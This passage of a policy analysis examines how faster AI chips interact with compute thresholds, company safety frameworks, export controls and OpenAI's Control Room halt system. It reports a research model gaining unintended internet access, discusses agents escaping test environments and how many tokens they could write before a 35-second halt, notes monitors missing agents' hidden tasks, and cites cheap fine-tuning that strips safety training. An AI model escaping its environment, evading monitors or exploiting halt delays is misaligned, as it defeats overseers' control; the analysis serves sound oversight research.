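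Ansari gives a timeline of "6 to 8+ years" for the most important mechanisms, but the inputs add up to between 5.5 and 8 years. Work that began in April 2026, when the paper came out, would then finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. If the leverage disappears in 2032, only the fastest development would finish in time. If it lasts until 2036, even the slowest would have at least two years to spare, a wider margin than the "narrow" one Ansari describes for both scenarios.

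The four years allowed for deployment also seem longer than necessary at current growth. With sales rising 2.5-fold a year, a feature in every new chip would cover 90% of the stock in two and a half years. Deployment would then finish earlier, between spring 2030 and late 2032. Each year without serious development work delays all these dates by a year, so Ansari's case for starting early still holds.

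The three trends have different effects, though. Only the spread of manufacturing affects whether a government can get a feature into new chips. Distributed training and better algorithms affect whether controlling large clusters still achieves much once chips have the feature. Neither makes much difference to a rule about the computer in a delivery robot, because that computer doesn't train large models.

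Despite the urgency, Ansari also recommends caution about legislation. Governments should pay for research now and start agreeing on chip registries and security specifications, but they shouldn't pass laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built, because unenforceable mandates damage a regulator's credibility. This is still co-design, but the legal requirement comes last, so chip makers have little reason to build the mechanisms in the meantime, a problem IFP identified. One way around this is CNAS's suggestion that the US Commerce Department promise better access to export markets to firms that install a specified set of security features.

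### Could software do the job instead?

The obvious alternative is to put the safeguards in software and in the rules for using it, where people can change them quickly. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) opposes restricting the intelligence of AI systems and would limit what they may do, where they may operate and how much autonomy they have. A developer can update a filter the day it discovers a problem. The filter can also check what the model is writing or doing, whereas a chip that counts operations can't distinguish steering a car from helping someone break into a bank.

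However, anyone with access to a model's weights can easily remove its software safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove protections designed to resist tampering. Nobody can recall or patch a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Cryptography could in principle prove, without special hardware, what software a remote computer is running, but IFP considers such proofs still far too expensive for AI.

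So the argument for hardware is strongest when the user is the adversary. Even then, Gomes assigns hardware only part of the job, alongside software, institutions and legal liability, because a chip that logs a training run doesn't make anyone accountable for the result.

By contrast, deployment rules suit a carmaker well, because it controls the software in its cars, wants the brakes to work and can expect lawsuits if they don't. People are far too slow to approve each decision of a driving system that plans its path in about a tenth of a second, so a machine has to do the checking. But that doesn't mean the check has to be in the AI chip, or that the chip's sale should depend on it.

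Engineers have a narrower reason to design safety rules and hardware together. If the software that checks the driving model runs on the same chip, the two compete for memory bandwidth, and the check may come late when the model is busiest. Engineers can reserve capacity for the check or give it a separate circuit with its own sensor, but they must decide before production. *AI+HW 2035* calls for design methods of this kind, which treat the robustness of model and hardware together and provide guarantees about how the whole system behaves. A carmaker can adopt these methods without giving anyone else the power to switch off the chip.

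### Fixing the wrong rule

Designing safety rules and hardware together means making decisions early, when people may know too little to make them well. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too much depends on the technology to change it cheaply. Chips are an extreme case because their design is fixed once production starts.

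If the United States had acted on the CNAS report in January 2024 and required every new AI chip to meter the computation used for training, the first such chips would have arrived between mid-2025 and early 2028, by CNAS's estimate. But in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons at length before answering. Ansari points out that longer reasoning at inference can make a model considerably more dangerous without any extra training. A meter that tracked only training would have missed that increase in danger. Ansari also found mechanisms for governing inference "almost entirely absent" from the literature. This gap is serious for real-time systems, which raise concern because of what they do at inference, and an early mandate would have built it into the chips.

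Caps on communication between chips, meant to prevent large training runs, have also become less effective. Ansari cites research showing that developers can now distribute large-scale training with a hundredth of the bandwidth. Future chips could invalidate other assumptions. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) looks at neuromorphic chips, which pass signals in bursts as neurons do and can change as they run. Existing audit methods fit these chips poorly because they largely assume static hardware that runs on a clock.

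Supporters of co-design reasonably reply that engineers can build in the means of enforcement and leave the rule itself open. CNAS proposed bandwidth limits that an exporter could adjust after sale, so a government wouldn't have to commit to one approach for a whole generation of hardware. IFP likewise wants secure firmware updates that can change the rules on a chip already in use. Engineers would then need to settle only what nobody can add later, chiefly a well-protected key, a way to detect tampering and circuits that measure the right things.

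The last of these is still speculative, though perhaps only modestly so. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts memory accesses as well as arithmetic operations. Memory traffic mostly determines how fast a chip can decode, so the memory count could reveal more about inference than the arithmetic count. But NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so a determined user might falsify the readings.

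Flexibility also gives whoever can change the rules on a chip after sale power over its owner, so owners have reason to be wary. CNAS itself cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposed to improve security but contained a back door for government officials to read private data.

### What firmware can do now

Governments may not have to wait for new chips. Firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, can provide basic versions of location checks, licences and attestation on chips that companies have already bought. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that this could take months and reports that NVIDIA already seems to offer location verification as an option. CNAS recommended starting with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then moving to chips that visibly show when someone has tampered with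 them, and leaving fully tamper-proof designs for later generations of chips.

This weakens the premise about permanent circuits, at least for cooperative users, because a cloud company that wants to prove its compliance has no reason to physically attack its own chips. Against a hostile owner, firmware is only as secure as the hardware it runs on, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the security of existing devices as limited.

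Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips would give stronger protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this equipment would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But someone would first have to find the chips through owners' reports, intelligence work or whistleblowers, and the owners with the most to hide are the least likely to report them. Setting requirements for new chips avoids this search because inspectors can check them at the factory.

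## Do current laws and company frameworks respond to faster hardware?

Current laws and company frameworks mostly do not respond to faster hardware. The European and Californian laws decide which models to cover by how much computation was used to train them, and running an existing model on faster chips does not change that amount. The leading AI companies instead test what a model can do. Those tests could detect the effect of better hardware, but only if someone repeats them after the hardware improves.

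### How the thresholds work

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual additions and multiplications). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

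California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers of models above it must publish a report with each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

The usual way of counting is simple. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* adds pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, to the fine-tuning that follows. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations and treats all number formats alike. For a language model, a common estimate is:

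training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

Researchers can also estimate the total from the hardware. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If 25,000 H100s achieve 40% of that rate in practice, they would reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days and 10^26 in about 116 days.

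The AI Act and SB 53 both count computation beyond pretraining. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. But neither law counts the computation a model uses to serve people after its release.

Regulators also have to rely largely on the totals that developers report. Ansari found that no jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check them. Outside researchers often have no total to check. According to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

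### Ability added after training

Training computation predicts a model's ability well as long as developers keep training models the same way. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law links training computation to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed.

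However, developers keep changing how they build models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a more capable model without a matching increase in training computation. A developer can fine-tune a model, use an existing model to help train another, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or let the model use more computation at inference. The broad legal definitions of training narrow the fine-tuning loophole, at least when one developer does all the work, but leave the inference loophole open.

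That loophole is large, because on many reasoning benchmarks a hundredfold increase in the inference budget raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%. For anyone with a deadline, that budget is limited by speed as well as money. In ten seconds, a model can write 600 tokens at 60 tokens a second, or about 34,000 at the speed that Artificial Analysis measured on the Groq 3 LPX. If the score rises by the same amount each time the budget doubles, this 57-fold increase would raise it from 20% to about 73%.

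This illustration is rough, because the fast result came from a fairly small model and scores on some benchmarks level off much sooner. But whatever the gain, the training computation and the developer's legal duties would stay the same.

Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem, because a single task uses so little compute by comparison. Writing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights that spends a million tokens on one problem uses about 2 × 10^17 operations, or one fifty-millionth of the EU threshold. A useful limit on inference would need to apply per task and be set much lower, and neither law has such a limit.

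Faster inference also helps developers train better models, and the count of operations may understate this effect too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes long attempts at each problem, so the chips spend much of their time generating tokens and perform relatively few operations an hour. Batching the attempts reduces the understatement but may not eliminate it.

### Frontier models below 10^26

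A compute threshold can fall behind advances in AI ability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI ability.

The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification from Anthropic. In the replies, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to report incidents. But the requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the law's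 compute threshold.

A training run of this size is also a small part of a leading developer's computing. On the assumptions above, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost roughly $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Such a run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes on experiments and on running models, most of which a count of operations per model leaves out.

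Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for training compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold alone would miss some capable models and that it had left the "Hugging Face incident" outside regulation, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That security incident was connected with OpenAI's testing of its models and involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

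Other researchers want to raise the European threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to move it from 10^25 to 10^26 because training runs have grown so much since legislators chose the number. Both proposals address a real problem, since higher spending pushes ordinary models over a fixed threshold and better methods let exceptional models stay under it. But moving the threshold to fix either problem makes the other worse. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

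The United States briefly had a rule that responded to faster hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting requirements for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, if their internal network was also fast enough. Reaching that level in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 50,000 H100s but only about 5,700 Rubin GPUs, so the rule would have covered smaller clusters as chips improved. However, it measured arithmetic and not memory bandwidth, so it would have been a poor guide to how fast a cluster could reason. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

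### Revenue, perplexity and other measures

Most of the other measures available to legislators and companies also stay the same when a finished model moves to faster chips.

| What decides whether a rule applies | Example | Effect of moving a finished model to faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | None |
| Developer's revenue | Additional test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None, unless sales grow |
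| Prediction of text | OpenAI's proposed limit | None |
| Performance on capability tests | Company frameworks | Possibly large, if someone retests |
| Share of computing spent on AI research | A proposed cap | The same share buys more research |

**Revenue** is the easiest to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but only if they have also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that trains efficiently enough to keep every model below that compute threshold is exempt, whatever its revenue. A law that used revenue alone would close this gap, but it would exempt a start-up with an extremely capable model and few customers, because revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a company's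 models are.

**Perplexity** is OpenAI's suggestion. It measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = e^loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a lower number means better prediction. It is e raised to the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

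Measuring perplexity would fix one important weakness of compute thresholds. If a developer discovers a more efficient way to pretrain a model, its perplexity falls even though the number of operations doesn't rise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has also continued to track progress, unlike many benchmarks, which become useless once models score close to 100%.

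Kaplan objects mainly that perplexity measures a model after pretraining and so excludes whatever it gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on perplexity could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

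Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These comparisons are imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and the index combines results from different test setups. Still, a 22-point gap at equal loss is unlikely to be noise. Part of o3's advantage also comes from reasoning at length before it answers, so a limit on perplexity would leave out the inference budget, just as compute thresholds do.

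Developers could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but they might miss a subtler one. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

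Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal as one part of a broader system. They think a modest slowdown under an imperfect standard is better than none, and that developers could improve the standard later. That is reasonable if the limit is a first step, but the limit would be weak as a permanent rule because they also think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

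Kaplan would add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power among different uses.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose turning that last measure into a **cap on research computing**. Independent auditors would verify the share of computing each company uses to make AI more capable, and companies would keep that share below an agreed limit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for such research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

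Such a cap would include the inference that AI agents use when they do research, which a training threshold leaves out. But it would allow more research as hardware improves. If a company's total computing grew 2.5-fold in a year, a 15% cap would allow 2.5 times as much research by the end of the year. To hold research steady, the cap would have to fall to 6%.

### What the company frameworks test

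Company frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. They then test for those capabilities and use the results to decide whether to continue developing a model or release it.

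A new chip, a faster response or a lower price per token is not in itself a reason to retest a model under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Earlier versions of two company frameworks came closer to responding to faster hardware. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Testing every few months will also pick up some of the gains from cheaper inference, even if nobody planned for them.

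Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports, but these can become outdated quickly. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covered events only up to July 15. At METR's current trend, time horizons grow by about 21% in a month. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this section of the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests. Outsiders therefore have limited means of checking how large an inference budget those tests allowed.

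A test's token budget matters because a dangerous capability may appear only when a model reasons for long enough. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that testers should use a model's highest-capability settings, but the highest setting a company offers depends partly on what its current hardware can deliver at an acceptable speed and price. A model that fails to design a cyberattack with a million tokens might still succeed with a hundred million.

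Testers can allow for cheaper inference by spending, say, ten times as much on each task as a likely attacker could afford. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, hardware improvements alone would take almost six years to use up that tenfold margin. More efficient software would shorten that time, but gradual price declines look manageable if companies account for them in their test budgets.

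Sudden jumps in speed are harder to plan for. They matter little to someone using a model to design a pathogen, who can wait longer for the answer, but they could matter a great deal in an attack on a computer network whose defenders are responding at the same time. Testers who gave a model unlimited time would catch this danger but would overstate what the model can do on slow hardware. If they instead used slow hardware and a realistic deadline, they could miss the danger and would have to repeat the test when faster chips arrived.

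The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring new tests when inference gets cheaper. It describes how developers can comply with the AI Act and lists inference compute among the possible triggers for lighter tests between full assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. However, developers choose their own triggers, so cheaper inference leads to a new test only if the developer has chosen it as a trigger.

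These frameworks and thresholds barely address the models in cars and robots. By the formula above, a driving model with 10 billion weights and a trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. A much faster on-board computer could let this model reason for longer before it brakes, but would not bring it any closer to the threshold for the law's duties on the most capable models.

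### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, but neither did so because of new hardware. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

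On September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. A few days earlier, it had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the check from a model's release to its training, when a dangerous ability may first appear.

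Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

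| Measure | Length | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | – | – |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | 11 days | – | – |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | 2–3 days | – |
| Wait before research use | 14 days per model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated office work | 37 days |
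| Proposed legal wait | 60–90 days per model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even several times the estimate would be only a week or two. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new generation of model. But Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable.

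In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Six waits would add up to 84 days if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days, because research wouldn't stop.

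These estimates come from one group's model, and the uncertainty is wide. They also measure only delay. A pause can be useful if a company uses it to fix a specific weakness, such as a research environment with an unintended route to the internet. But a pause of this length does very little to close the gap between hardware and legislation, because chip makers keep selling during it. If their quarterly sales double every nine months, they grow about 11% in six weeks.

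### How much a model can write in 35 seconds

According to *Control Room*, OpenAI has also built a central system that tracks every research job involving inference and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models it controls stop too.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the delay. When a monitor flags a job, it sends the job's identity to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, but it keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions that can take up to 35 seconds to update. OpenAI aims to stop jobs instantly. Its services for customers have separate shutdown procedures.

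The amount a model can write before the halt takes effect is its speed multiplied by the delay:

1,000 tokens a second × 35 seconds = 35,000 tokens

At 60 tokens a second, a model can write only 2,100 tokens during the same 35-second delay. At the Groq 3 LPX's measured speed of 3,431 tokens a second, it can write about 120,000. OpenAI would have to cut the delay to about 0.6 seconds to keep the total at 2,100 on that system. A job that runs 100 copies of a model, each at 1,000 tokens a second, could write 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds.

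Tokens are an imperfect measure of harm. An agent often has to wait for a program to finish or a website to respond, and a faster chip doesn't shorten those waits. But an agent that has already found a way out of its test environment may need only a few short commands to use it, so even 2,100 tokens could be too many. Blocking the action before it happens is better protection.

Monitoring models also benefit from faster chips, and they have an advantage over agents because processing text is much faster than generating it. For a monitor with 50 billion weights, processing 35,000 tokens of an agent's output takes about 3.5 × 10^15 operations. A single Rubin GPU could do that in 0.2 seconds at its peak rate, or in 0.5 seconds at 40% of its peak. An agent generating 1,000 tokens a second would take 35 seconds to produce the same text.

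The monitor loses some of this lead if it has to reason before reaching a verdict. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning at the Rubin GPU's maximum of 384 tokens a second would take just over five seconds, during which the agent could write another 5,200. At the LPX's measured speed, the monitor would need about 0.6 seconds. A company that buys faster chips for its agents but leaves its monitors on older ones therefore loses protection it could have kept by upgrading both.

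A monitor's speed is of little use if it doesn't recognize what it reads. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests in which agents had a hidden task alongside their assigned one and another model reviewed their actions. The reviewer's success rate in catching them depended on the relative strength of the two models. A small, fast monitor may therefore miss what a slower, more capable one would catch. Faster chips ease this trade-off by letting the more capable model finish in time. They don't shorten the delay in Control Room's permission check, which OpenAI has to reduce by changing its software.

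## Can the sale of chips be tied to conditions?

The United States already ties sales of AI chips to conditions. To ship NVIDIA's H200 to China, an exporter must have samples tested by an American laboratory, describe the buyer's security, and list certain foreign companies that will use the chips remotely. These conditions concern how powerful the chip is, where it goes and who uses it, but not whether the AI system running on it is safe.

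### How export rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sorts AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it works with shorter numbers. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for data-centre chips with enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. Without the density test, a company could avoid these controls by selling the same computing power as several smaller chips.

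BIS added that test in October 2023. The original 2022 rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more, so NVIDIA could make the A800 legal by slowing its communications without slowing its arithmetic. Neither version counted memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could sell the H20, which has fast memory, in China. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence too.

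### The January 2026 rule on the H200

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB a second. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to include products already on the market. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of at least 140,000, far above the limit.

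To get this review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be at most half of what American customers have received;
- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has listed any remote cloud users from China and seven other places;
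- a cloud company using the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

The laboratory test most resembles what supporters of co-design want, because the hardware must pass a technical check before its release. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But the laboratory only confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the application states. BIS could ask the same laboratories to check for a well-protected private key or a tamper-evident case without changing the procedure much. Testing the AI model this way would be much harder, because the buyer chooses the model after delivery and can replace it at any time.

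The clause on weights restricts who may receive an AI model but does not regulate how the model behaves. It is also difficult to enforce. BIS plans to confirm exporters' certifications routinely, but it can visit a laboratory in Texas much more easily than it can find out who copied a file from a data centre in Guizhou.

The 50% cap is more restrictive than it looks. If American customers have received a million H200s, China can have up to 500,000. The count runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so China's allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

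The most relevant number for real-time reasoning is the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB a second. At that limit, a chip running a model that reads 50 GB per token can generate at most 130 tokens a second, about a third of the Rubin GPU's 384. The H200, at 4,800 GB a second, can generate 96. However, a buyer can split the model across eight H200s, which raises the maximum to 768, although coordination between the chips would reduce the gain. A limit on each chip therefore makes fast reasoning in China more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

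The bandwidth limit also counts only DRAM, the memory beside the processor, and leaves out the SRAM that makes the Groq 3 LPX so fast. The LPX probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because the rule, according to its summary, covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. But if BIS reuses the definition for later chips, it will overlook the fastest decoding hardware.

### Approved but not shipped

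By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved licences to export more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to China (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records, which a House committee released in November, list them as "Approved, not shipped". In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

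China also imposed conditions. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August the Chinese government was approving H200 imports one application at a time, and that companies had to keep most of their American-approved allowance outside the mainland.

Sales then picked up briefly. NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed by May. On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them.

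The rule is therefore in force, but as of mid-November no chips were moving under it. It is a poor test of whether buyers would keep their promises, because few of them have had the chips for more than a few months. It does show that approval from the seller's government isn't enough for a sale to go through. The quality of the review is also in doubt, since a case-by-case review is of little use if officials don't have time to study each case. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

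### Renting instead of buying

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could legally rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS decision, confirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed International, which put billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies.

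BIS closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for an export to anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details:

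- Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- The rule also covers later transfers and changes of use, so an owner can't import chips for local customers and then switch to Chinese ones.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

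The interim rule already binds exporters, but BIS may revise it after public comments close on January 19, 2027.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, or at most 86 Rubin GPUs. Because the limit is based on performance, it covers smaller installations as chips improve, without BIS having to amend it. But it restricts training much more than inference. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, 85 Rubin GPUs would need more than six months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models. Together they have about 24 TB of memory, enough for a model with many trillions of weights, and they could start serving a finished model to thousands of users on the day they arrived. A Chinese company that mainly wants fast answers from an existing model may not need to exceed the limit.

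The rental gap stayed open for four years after the first chip controls, at least partly for political reasons. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months. In its announcement, BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, whereas BIS usually drafts rules and other agencies comment. Better chips or better forecasts of chip performance would not have shortened the delay.

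The November rule governs who may use chips remotely. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The removed parts included the export category that applied directly to the weights of advanced AI models.

### Locating a chip by its reply time

A condition on a chip's location is only useful if someone can check it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is a poor choice because a smuggler can fake the signal and the real one often can't get through a data centre's walls. The leading alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to reply to a message.

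A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

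A round trip of 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only be due to a bad network.

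Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses Malaysia, a known smuggling route, to illustrate location verification. If a chip in the south of the country answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer, however good its connection.

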